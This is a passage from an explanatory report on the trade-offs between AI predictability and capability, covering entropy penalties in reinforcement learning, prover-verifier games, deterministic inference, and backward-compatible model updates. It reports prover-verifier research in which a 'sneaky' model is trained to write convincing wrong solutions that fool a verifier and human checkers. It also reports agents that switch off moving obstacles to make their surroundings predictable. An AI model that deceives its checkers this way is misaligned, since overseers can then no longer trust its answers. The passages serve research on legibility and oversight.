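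In one small navigation task, part of the floor was slippery, and an agent crossing it had a 35% chance of spinning in a random direction. Penalised agents learned to go around the slippery part, but ordinary agents didn't. In another task, agents could switch off moving obstacles, which cut the reward for reaching the goal from 1 to 0.95. Penalised agents consistently switched them off, giving up 5% of the reward to make their surroundings more predictable. That might be welcome in an empty warehouse, but a robot trained this way would also have a reason to stop other people's machines if it couldn't predict their movements.

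The table gives average scores for three simulated walking robots, with ten agents trained separately for each setting. In all three, each increase in *k* made the robot's movements more predictable.

| Weight of the penalty (*k*) | Walker | Ant | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,145 | 3,014 | 5,192 |
| 0.05 | 3,414 | 3,185 | 5,116 |
| 0.1 | 2,279 | 2,634 | 5,342 |
| 0.25 | 1,794 | 1,612 | 5,687 |
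| 0.5 | 1,212 | 1,218 | 4,463 |

The smallest penalty did not clearly lower scores. The largest penalty lowered the walker's and the ant's scores by about 60%. The half-cheetah did best with a moderate penalty, but scores varied so much between runs that this could be chance.

These figures may understate how much worse the ant walked. With the largest penalty, it stayed upright for an average of 986 of 1,000 time steps, compared with 808 without a penalty. In the standard version of this simulation, the ant earns a point for every time step it stays upright, which would account for most of the 1,218 points, so the most predictable ant may have hardly walked.

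The score also depends on the learning algorithm. With a different algorithm and a weight of 1, the ant scored 6,173, about twice the highest ant score in the table. Jarne Ornia and colleagues did not report that algorithm's score without the penalty, so their results don't show how much the penalty lowered it.

In simulated motorway driving, the agent earned reward for speed and lost some for collisions. With *k* = 0.5, it drove 10% more slowly than an ordinary agent and stopped overtaking. It earned 8% less reward per time step, but its drives lasted 21% longer, so it earned 11% more per drive. Whether the penalty improved performance therefore depends on which of these measures is used. At a roundabout, the penalised agent kept up a constant high speed, which might worry other drivers. It did so because the roundabout was the hardest part to predict and driving fast got it out sooner.

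The robots' movements became more predictable to a neural network that knew each robot's state and chosen action. A pedestrian doesn't know which action a car has chosen, and Jarne Ornia and colleagues did not ask people to predict anything.

### When the penalty makes an agent more robust

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, penalise an agent for the information it takes from its surroundings. The agent has an internal model that predicts what it will observe next, and the penalty covers only the information that the model failed to predict:

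training reward = task reward − *λ* × (bits used − bits predicted)

Here *λ* is the penalty per bit. The agent can reduce its total penalty by ignoring irrelevant details, predicting better, or choosing situations that are easier to predict. In a driving simulation, agents with a small information budget overtook fewer cars and left larger gaps, because driving close to another car requires precise information about that car's position.

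Such an agent can cope better when conditions change. Eysenbach and colleagues randomly removed some of the agents' observations. Their method did about as well as others when no observations were missing and better when many were, because the agent could rely on its own predictions. They also disturbed simulated ants, which flipped over if they used 3 or more bits per observation but stayed upright if they used fewer. Ants limited to few bits also coped better with heavier bodies and slippery floors.

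Eysenbach and colleagues also prove a limit on how much an agent loses if it stops observing altogether and acts only on its predictions. The loss is at most

largest possible reward × √(*C*/2)

where *C* is the number of bits the agent uses per episode. At 0.02 bits, the agent loses at most 10% of the largest possible reward. At 2 bits, the limit equals the entire reward and so guarantees nothing. An agent that uses 0.3 bits per observation passes 2 bits after seven observations, so the evidence for robustness in practice comes from the experiments.

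Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that agents with small budgets often earn less reward on the tasks they trained for, and they think this is probably unavoidable. A developer who tests only under training conditions will therefore see that the penalty lowers reward but miss its benefit.

### Answers that a weaker checker can follow

Training a language model only to get the right answer can make its solutions hard to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models from the GPT-4 family on primary-school mathematics. As training continued, the solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate at spotting errors.

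Kirchner and colleagues then tried a training game with several rounds. In each round, a small model, the verifier, first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A much larger model, the prover, then practises convincing the verifier, earning reward for correct solutions in its helpful role and for incorrect ones in its sneaky role. The next round's verifier learns from these solutions too, so it becomes harder to fool. The game needs problems with known answers, because the reward depends on whether each solution is correct.

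By the end of training, people could judge the model's helpful solutions about as well as those it wrote before training. The model also solved many more problems than before, though fewer than the model trained only for correctness. OpenAI, where Kirchner and colleagues did the work, reports that the method kept half of the improvement from correctness-only training. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60% for the method and 80% for correctness-only training, which implies that the model started at about 40%. Researchers call the lost accuracy a "legibility tax".

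The training helps readers who don't know the correct answer tell whether the model's answer is right. Like confidence stated after a task, this help comes too late for anyone deciding whether to assign the task.

The earlier formula for known and random errors shows when a loss of 20 percentage points might be worthwhile. Suppose readers catch every error in the readable solutions and none in the unreadable ones. The less accurate model is then better than the 80% model only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. Real readers miss some errors in readable solutions and catch some in unreadable ones, so the harm would have to be greater still to justify the less accurate model.

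The verifier's size also matters. The method worked with verifiers trained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the computation used to train the prover. With a verifier ten times smaller than that range, training became unstable and the prover was weak. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well but its solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better training settings would have helped in both cases.

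The game also trains the same model to write convincing wrong solutions on request. In a pilot study with design flaws, people caught fewer of these solutions in later rounds.

### Separating the solver from the explainer

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that a model could reason first and then write a separate proof for the reader. Kim and Lee tested a version of this idea with two models. They trained a solver only to get correct answers. A translator then rewrites each solution so that a smaller verifier can check it, but keeps the solver's answer. The table gives accuracy on 1,024 test problems.

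| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single model trained with a method like that of Kirchner and colleagues | 22.3% |

The translator removed almost all of the accuracy loss, but it requires training a second model and running it on every answer.

The comparison with the single model may make the translator look better than it is. The single model had to write its proof without reasoning privately first, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low score. Their models were also small and old. They did not test whether people could check the rewritten solutions, and observed only that the solutions became shorter and better structured.

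A translated solution also may not reflect how the solver reached its answer. For the 43% of problems that the solver got wrong, a faithful translator writes up a wrong answer. The translation protects the reader only if it makes the mistake easier to see.

### Identical outputs from identical inputs

A language model often produces different text from the same prompt, even at a temperature of zero, where it always picks the word it scores highest. Horace He and the company Thinking Machines Lab investigated why in a 2025 article that *Notes & Learnings* (2025) summarises.

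Part of the explanation is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post on OpenAI's forum, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the computer loses the 0.1 when it rounds. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

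He found that the order varies mainly because a server processes several users' requests together, in batches whose size depends on how busy it is. The software divides up the additions differently for batches of different sizes, which changes the rounding. If two words have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and every later word depends on that choice. A user can therefore get a different answer just because more people are using the service. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because a chip's parallel calculations finish at unpredictable times, but the calculations a model normally performs to produce text usually don't depend on which one finishes first.

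The remedy is software that performs the additions in the same order whatever the batch size. According to Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs without this software, and all the outputs matched with it. Morph, which sells tools for editing code with AI, says the same job takes about 34% longer with the software. The slowdown is likely to vary with the model and hardware, and to shrink as engineers improve the software.

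There is no reason to expect a loss of accuracy, because the additions are equally precise in any order. Reproducibility can also help training. Reinforcement learning often assumes that the answers come from exactly the model being trained, but rounding differences between the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model violate this assumption. In He's experiments, training became unstable when researchers neither removed these differences nor corrected for them.

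If the software is reproducible, an overseer with a copy of the model and the exact prompt can find out every word of the output in advance by running the copy. Someone without a copy benefits much less from reproducibility. They can predict the answer to a prompt they have already tried, but a slight rewording may still produce a different answer.

### Combining several attempts

When a model's answers vary between runs, a user can combine several of them. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As statistical theory predicts, the variance fell in proportion to the size of the group, *E*, while the bias stayed the same:

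error = bias² + variance/*E*

Suppose a model has a bias² of 0.10 and a variance of 0.30. A single attempt has an error of 0.40 and an error-incoherence of 0.75. Averaging four attempts reduces these to 0.175 and 0.43, and averaging 32 reduces them to about 0.11 and 0.09. Most of the benefit comes from the first few attempts, although each attempt takes the same amount of compute.

Combining attempts can also make a system wrong more consistently. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and picks the right one 40% of the time on certain questions. A majority vote over 33 attempts would be right about 12% of the time. Outcome consistency would rise from 0.04 to 0.58, so users could predict the result much better, but mainly because it would usually be wrong. On questions that the model gets right 60% of the time, the same vote would raise accuracy to about 88%. Voting improves overall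 accuracy only if the gains on some questions exceed the losses on others.

Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging is impractical when an agent acts in the world, because the agent usually can't undo one attempt before making the next. For example, an agent usually can't unsend an email to try another version, whereas a model can answer an exam question 32 times and have its answers averaged.

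Using more computing for longer reasoning also slightly reduced error-incoherence in most models. Hägele and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning helps models notice and correct their own mistakes, but they can't confirm this because companies don't publish how they implement the reasoning settings.

### Whether simple models are less accurate

A developer can also choose a model simple enough for people to understand, such as a short decision tree or a formula with a few weights. Many practitioners assume that this reduces accuracy. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) tested this assumption on two public-policy problems: identifying Portuguese school students at risk of failing, and identifying expensive houses in King County, Washington, for tax inspectors to visit.

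They compared three complex models with four simple ones. They assumed officials could help or inspect only a quarter of the cases, so they measured precision among the quarter that each model ranked highest. The table gives the best result for each type of model.

| Measure | Complex models | Simple models |
|---|---|---|
| Students, accuracy | 89% | 88% |
| Students, precision in the top quarter | 77% | 77% |
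| Houses, accuracy | 89% | 88% |
| Houses, precision in the top quarter | 85% | 78% |

Three of the four comparisons show little or no loss of performance. The difference in the last one matters in practice. With 1,000 houses and 250 inspections, inspectors using the complex model would visit about 18 more houses that belonged on the list.

INSEAD Knowledge describes a broader comparison on nearly 100 standard datasets. On almost 70% of them, a more explainable model could replace a complex one without losing accuracy. On the rest, the simpler model was less accurate. The models classified records, so the results don't show whether a simple model could replace a language model.

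Bell and colleagues also tested whether people could predict the simple models better. They recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 in property. Each participant used one complex and one simple model, and predicted each model's output for one student or house. On average, participants predicted both types about equally well, and they found the simple ones more confusing. Bell and colleagues suggest that formulas and tree diagrams overloaded some participants with information.

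The most accurate complex model in both problems was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and accounted for the extra 7 percentage points on houses. Participants used a random forest instead, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can predict XGBoost. The random forest's precision in the top quarter was no higher than that of the better simple model participants saw.

Participants may also have relied on common sense. Someone who expects a student with many absences to fail will probably expect a program to predict the same, whether it is simple or complex. With only one prediction per model, participants also had no chance to learn how each model behaved. A simple model might have an advantage after weeks of use, or in the unusual cases where its prediction contradicts common sense.

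### Which costs are losses of ability

The table separates changes that made a system worse at its task from those that only made it more expensive to run.

| Change | What became more predictable, and to whom | Cost | Kind of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small penalty on entropy rate | Walking robots' movements, to a neural network | None detected | Vanishes |
| Large penalty on entropy rate | The same | About 60% of the score for two of three robots | Loss of ability |
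| Penalty on information | The agent's observations, to its own internal model | Often a lower score in familiar conditions, but a higher one after some changes | Loss of ability in familiar conditions |
| Training one model for checkable answers | Whether an answer is right, to a smaller model and to people in a hurry | About 20 percentage points of accuracy | Loss of ability |
| Adding a translator | Whether an answer is right, to a smaller model | 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, and a second model to train and run | Expense |
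| Reproducible software | The exact output, to anyone who has seen it before or has a copy of the model | About 34% overhead | Expense |
| Averaging up to 32 attempts | The answer, to someone who has seen an earlier one | Up to 32 times the computing | Expense |
| Longer reasoning | The same, slightly and in most models | More computing and waiting | Expense |
| Choosing a simple model | No improvement found when people predicted its verdicts | From nothing to 7 percentage points, depending on the data and the measure | Often vanishes |

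If the budget is fixed, paying for repeated attempts can still reduce ability. A company that can afford 32 attempts by a small model might get better answers from one attempt by a model that costs 32 times as much. To measure how much ability that company would give up for consistency, researchers would have to compare the two options at the same price, which Hägele and colleagues did not do.

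## Replacing a familiar system with a better one

Many organisations switch to a better version of an AI system when the supplier releases one, and never retrain the system themselves. Some of what their staff had learned about the old version then no longer applies. An update can therefore make a system more accurate but, for a while, less predictable to the people who know it best.

### Counting new errors

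Microsoft Research's *Creating better AI partners* (2019) gives the example of a doctor who has found a diagnosis program most helpful with her older patients. The program is right 95% of the time. An update raises its accuracy to 98% but introduces new errors on older patients. The doctor doesn't know about these errors, so she keeps trusting the program with those patients.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) proposed the compatibility score in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* to measure how many such errors an update introduces. The score is the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right, so it is 1 if the update introduces no new errors. Suppose that on a ten-case test, the old version gets cases 1 to 6 right and the new one gets cases 4 to 10 right. Accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, but the new version gets only three of the old version's six right answers,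 so compatibility is 0.5.

A compatibility score is hard to interpret without knowing the new version's accuracy. If the two versions' errors were unrelated, the new version would be as accurate on the cases the old one got right as on the rest, so the score would equal the new version's accuracy (0.7 in this example). A very accurate new version can't score low. In the doctor's case, the new program errs on 2 patients in 100. Even if both are among the 95 patients the old program got right, compatibility is 93/95, or 0.98.

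The doctor could still have a problem despite that high score. If 10 of the 100 patients are elderly and both errors fall on them, the program's accuracy for elderly patients may have dropped from 100% to 80%. The score counts all new errors, whether or not anyone had learned to rely on the system in those cases. Bansal and colleagues also define a stricter, personal standard, under which an update must introduce no errors on inputs where a given user trusts the system. The general score covers every case because developers seldom know when each user trusts the system.

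### An update halfway through a game

Bansal and colleagues used the assembly-line game described earlier to test the effect on people. In the game, workers learn when their AI adviser, Marvin, is wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a shorter version of their paper, describes the experiment. The game lasted 150 rounds, and an update at round 75 raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%.

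Before the update, Marvin erred on objects with two particular features, such as blue squares. For one group of teams, the update limited the errors to objects that also had a third feature, such as small blue squares, so it introduced no new errors. For another group, the update caused Marvin to err on objects it had previously got right. Compared with teams that received no update, the first group did better and the second did worse, even though the second group's update had made Marvin more accurate.

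The payoffs made the second result hard to avoid. A worker who knows exactly when Marvin is right earns 3.2 cents a round at 80% accuracy and 3.4 cents at 85%, so the update is worth 15 cents over the remaining 75 rounds. Accepting a single wrong verdict costs 16 cents, so a worker who discovers the new errors by making a mistake can't recover the loss before the game ends. A worker who makes four such mistakes needs 320 rounds to recover, but would need only 80 if a wrong verdict cost 4 cents instead of 16.

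The experiment is good evidence that people who already know a less accurate system can do better with it than with a more accurate replacement. One group got no update, so the loss can't be due to boredom or time. But the old Marvin's advantage came from familiarity, so it should shrink as workers learn the new rule. A hospital that expects to use the new version for five years has much less reason to refuse it than a worker with 75 rounds left.

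### Training a version to avoid new errors

Ordinary training takes no account of what the previous version got right. Bansal and colleagues first measured how compatible the resulting updates are. They trained a classifier on 200 examples and its replacement on 5,000, and averaged the results over 500 repetitions. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, the discrimination measure described earlier, which here shows how well the classifier separates, for instance, patients who died from those who survived.

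| Prediction and type of classifier | Area, 200 examples | Area, 5,000 examples | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, linear | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Credit risk, linear | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Hospital deaths, linear | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Reoffending, neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Credit risk, neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Hospital deaths, neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

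The third row is the most striking because the replacement is wrong on 60% of the cases that the old classifier got right. It also shows that a better area doesn't guarantee better accuracy. If the old classifier was right on 70% of all cases, its replacement is right on at most 58%. Accuracy can have risen only if the old classifier was right on less than 62.5%. The area depends on how a classifier ranks patients, not on the cutoff it uses to separate "will die" from "will survive". A shift in that cutoff may explain part of the low score, in which case moving it back would recover some of the lost cases without retraining.

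To make updates more compatible, Bansal and colleagues added a term to the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

new loss = *L* + *λ* × *D*

*L* is the ordinary loss on a case. *D* equals *L* if the old version got the case right, and 0 if it didn't. Cases that the old version got right therefore count 1 + *λ* times as much as cases it got wrong. Setting *λ* to 0 gives ordinary training, and raising it increases the penalty for errors that the old version didn't make.

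As *λ* rises, compatibility improves. The area barely falls at first, but it drops steeply in the second half of the range. The initial drop is probably small because many slightly different classifiers perform about equally well, so training can select one that is right where the old version was right. Beyond that point, preserving more of the old version's correct answers means losing some of the new ones. The researchers also tried training the new classifier to imitate the old one's probabilities, but this worked less well because the old classifier was less accurate and its confidence was less reliable.

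Nobody played the game with these retrained classifiers, so the results don't show how much a given rise in compatibility helps a team. That matters little to a developer on the flat part of the curve, where a classifier can become more compatible with almost no loss in performance.

Martinez, Gal and colleagues tried to protect the cases that matter to a particular user in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020). In their example, a doctor specialises in face moles. An update that raises a program's overall accuracy from 70% to 90% is bad for her if it leaves the program right on only 60% of face moles. Their method adds two groups of cases to the training loss: the user's own past cases, and the subset of these that the old version got right. It tries eight ways of combining these groups with the general data, and keeps the one that gives the user the best trade-off on cases held back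 from training.

The method increased the area under the trade-off curve by an average of 23% on records of ten students in an online tutoring system. One student's result improved by 307%, but half of the students gained less than 10%, and three of those did worse than with the general method. Gains tended to be larger for students whose records were unusual. The students stood in for users, but the system was predicting their own answers and they didn't rely on its advice. The experiment therefore tests the training method but doesn't show how well it would work for doctors.

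### Updates to language models

Language models change often, and a company that has adapted one to its own work has to repeat the adaptation for each new release. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024), a project at Apple, describes a way to do this with fewer new errors. The method further trains a copy of the adapted new model. Where the copy predicts the next piece of text correctly, it learns to match the new model, and where it is wrong, it learns to match the old one.

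The table shows some of Echterhoff and colleagues' results. They report new errors as a share of all cases, and dividing these figures by the old model's accuracy turns them into compatibility scores. HellaSwag tests how well a model chooses a sensible continuation of a text, and GSM8K tests primary-school mathematics.

| Update and task | Accuracy: old, new, new with MUSCLE | Compatibility: new, new with MUSCLE |
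|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 2, HellaSwag | 72.7%, 72.9%, 79.5% | 0.86, 0.92 |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, HellaSwag | 69.8%, 78.0%, 77.9% | 0.96, 0.95 |
| Llama 1 to 2, GSM8K | 24.5%, 33.1%, 36.7% | 0.65, 0.69 |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, GSM8K | 30.0%, 48.2%, 50.7% | 0.80, 0.86 |
| Phi 1 to 1.5, GSM8K | 3.4%, 30.0%, 27.0% | 0.41, 0.42 |

The ordinary update in the first row raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points but lost 14% of the old model's right answers. MUSCLE improved both figures. Higher accuracy explains only part of the gain in compatibility, since total errors fell by 24% but new errors fell by 41%. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that accuracy rose because the method combines knowledge from the two models. Compatibility reduced accuracy only in the last row, where the old model was almost always wrong. Imitating it there lowered accuracy by three points, with almost no benefit.

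Echterhoff and colleagues also argue that if a new model can't answer a question correctly, it should at least make the same mistake as the old model, because users may have learned to work around that mistake. The compatibility score doesn't measure this, since it counts only cases that the old version got right.

Those models are old and small, but the problem persists in recent commercial ones. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had language models grade the relevance of search results and compared the grades with people's. They kept the instructions fixed and changed only the model. With one set of instructions, replacing OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with people's grades from 56% to 36% on one collection of searches and from 60% to 39% on another.

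GPT-5 Mini lost nearly half of its predecessor's correct grades, if the figures Yu and colleagues report are shares of all grades. They write that it lost 28.0% of the correct grades, but agreement fell from 56% to 36%, which requires losing at least 36% of them. The figures do make sense as shares of all grades. With a second set of instructions, which breaks the grading into separate questions, agreement rose slightly, but the new model still lost about a quarter of the old one's correct grades. Replacing Gemini 3.7 Flash with 3.8 Flash, a smaller step, lost only about 5% with the first set of instructions.

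GPT-5 Mini isn't necessarily the worse judge. The first set of instructions derives from work with an early OpenAI model and may suit older models better. If so, a developer could recover much of the loss by rewriting the instructions, but would have to notice the problem first and check the new wording against people's grades.

Some apparent new errors are only variation between runs. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, therefore asked each version of two small open models 2,000 questions, ten times each. Average accuracy rose by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. Accuracy rose by more than chance variation would explain on 306 questions and fell on 254. For the other model, Llama, a quarter of the changes found by comparing single runs of each version did not persist over ten runs. The single runs used a temperature of zero and the repeated ones did not, so the difference in temperature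 may explain some of the disagreement.

If an operator could tell which answers an update would break, it could send those questions to the old model. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried to identify such answers in five updates of small open models. Among the questions in one multiple-choice set that the old model had got right, the new model's confidence identified the broken answers well (a discrimination of 0.82 to 0.85). But an operator doesn't normally know which questions the old model got right, and without that knowledge discrimination fell to about 0.6.

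Sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model also loses some correct answers that the new model would have given. Of three cases that Sheng and Lu describe, only one showed a clear net gain, of three tasks out of 164 programming tasks (1.8 percentage points). That gain is doubtful because they chose the warning signal after seeing the results.

### When users lose a model they know

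The best-documented objection to an update came after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o as the default for paying users. In early 2026, OpenAI announced that it would end developers' access to GPT-4o in February.

Some complaints were about work. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts and found that about 13% described practical dependence on GPT-4o, for example as part of a workflow. One user called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business". Others had spent a long time adapting the way they worked to the old model. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected Japanese and English comments from just after the switch. In one, a user complained that the new model struggled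 with reasoning and sometimes contradicted itself, and asked for the old one back as an option.

Much of the anger was about how OpenAI had handled the change. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) examined more than 57,000 posts and found that about 15% concerned experiences with GPT-4o, and another 15% concerned the company's response and whether users could trust it. Some users still complained about model choice after the old models returned. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) paraphrases one Reddit user who had found the option to go back "buried in settings", and another who said the service ignored their choice of model.

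These posts can't show that GPT-5 made people's work worse, or that it was less predictable. People who liked the change, or didn't notice it, had little reason to use the hashtag. GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in tone, ability and familiarity, and the complaints can't show which difference caused them. Users can also be wrong about the cause. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* compared the model generations and did not find the loss of empathy that many users had described. To measure the effect of the switch, OpenAI could have randomly moved half of the users who agreed to take part to GPT-5, left the rest with GPT-4o for three months, and compared how much work each group completed and how many errors it missed. Bansal and colleagues could draw a conclusion from their game because they had a comparison group.

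Developers who build products on a model usually have more protection than people who use a chat application. Many providers let developers request a fixed version by name and tell them in advance when it will be withdrawn. Until then, what users have learned about that version remains true. The notice period gives developers time to run the old and new versions on the same recorded cases. If an update breaks 5% of the cases that the old version got right, a test on 60 cases that the old version got right has a 95% chance of catching at least one failure. Finding out which kinds of cases are affected takes a much larger test. The dates for GPT-4o imply a notice period of two months or less, which may be short for a company with many products to check.

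### Failures with and without a reviewer

Worries about unreliable AI are common even apart from updates. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026), led by Saffron Huang, reports on interviews that a version of the company's model Claude conducted with 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries. The most common concern was unreliability (26.7%), followed by jobs and the economy (22.3%) and human autonomy (21.9%). People raised 2.3 concerns on average.

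The category covers invented facts, inaccuracy, fake citations and the burden of checking, so it combines low competence with low predictability. It would count someone whose assistant is often wrong in a familiar way the same as someone whose assistant is rarely wrong but always in surprising ways. The ranking also depends on who answers and how researchers ask. In a separate survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, Anthropic (2026) found that job loss was the most common fear, held by 64%. Active users have more chances to encounter errors firsthand. Nearly half of the lawyers among the Claude users had encountered them, yet lawyers also reported the highest rate of actual benefit to their decisions.

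Lawyers may benefit from an unreliable assistant because they check its work. Suppose a system drafts 100 letters and gets 90 right. Each correct letter saves 10 minutes, and each wrong one that goes out takes 120 minutes to fix. If nobody checks the letters, the system saves 900 minutes but its errors take 1,200 minutes to fix, a net loss of 300. Now suppose a reviewer spends 2 minutes on each letter, catches nine of the ten wrong ones and writes those by hand. With the same 10% failure rate, the system then saves 900 − 200 − 120 = 580 minutes.

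An update affects the two arrangements differently. Suppose the new version gets only 6 letters wrong, but the errors are in places where the reviewer has learned not to look, so the reviewer catches only half of them.

| Minutes saved per 100 letters | Old version, 10 wrong | New version, 6 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | −300 | 220 |
| With a reviewer | 580 | 380 |

The update is a clear improvement when nobody reviews the system's work, because nobody was relying on knowledge of the old errors. When someone does, the new version takes 200 minutes more than the old one until the reviewer learns where to look. The reviewer has to catch about 78% of the new version's errors for the update to break even. Organisations that review their system's work therefore have more reason to care about compatibility than those that run it unattended, for which the failure rate itself matters more.

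Unattended agents depend on compatibility if their operators have built rules around known failures, such as sending every letter in French to a person. If an update moves the errors to letters in Spanish, the rule no longer catches them, and no reviewer is there to notice. The delay before anyone finds out can matter more than the error rate. If an agent handles 1,000 refunds a day and an update makes it mishandle 1% of them, a weekly audit will find about 70 wrong refunds, while a clerk who approves every refund might stop the first wrong one.

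Agents also tend to take many steps, and some can't be undone. If a person approves each step, they can correct an error before the agent continues, but without that approval the agent may base its next ten steps on the error.

Published incidents involving such agents are as hard to interpret as complaints, because reports rarely include the number of tasks that went well. If a company reports five incidents in one million tasks before an update and ten in three million after it, the incident rate has fallen by a third, but a reader who sees only the counts could conclude that the new version is twice as dangerous. Comparing rates can also mislead if operators gave the new version harder work or watched it more closely. Running both versions on the same tasks, with the same monitoring, would remove these differences.
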